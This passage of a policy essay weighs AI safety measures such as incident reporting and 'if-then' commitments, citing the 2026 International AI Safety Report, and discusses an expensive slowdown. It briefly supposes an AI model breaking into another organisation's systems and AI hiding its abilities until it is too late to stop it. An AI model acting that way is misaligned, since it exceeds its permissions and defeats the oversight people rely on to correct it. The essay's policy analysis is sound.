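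All of these measures have costs, and an incident report is useless if nobody at the regulator reads it. A sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence that each measure's benefits exceed its costs. These are ordinary costs and benefits, which people can measure without agreeing about the risk of extinction.

For more expensive measures, a government or company can prepare now and act only if something specific happens. Neustadt and Fineberg's plan for the vaccine worked this way. In AI, people call such plans "if-then" commitments. A statement about the 2026 International AI Safety Report, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, lists them among practical approaches, along with model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It adds that the frameworks for managing these risks are still immature and have few numerical benchmarks.

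A company could promise, for example, to stop training more capable models if one of its models breaks into another organisation's systems, and not to resume until outside investigators have found the cause. A sceptic who thinks this will never happen should expect the promise to have almost no effect on the company's work, while a worried person gets a precaution that starts when there is evidence that it's needed. Both need the promise to specify which incidents count, because a company under pressure from its rivals will be tempted to decide that one doesn't.

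An if-then commitment helps only if its trigger is met before the catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to hide its abilities until it is too late to stop it will not think such a commitment is enough, and may want an immediate slowdown. A slowdown could easily cost a trillion dollars, and the cheap measures don't make it any easier to decide whether to have one. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the probability of catastrophe, and even more on whether a slowdown would make the catastrophe less likely or only postpone it.
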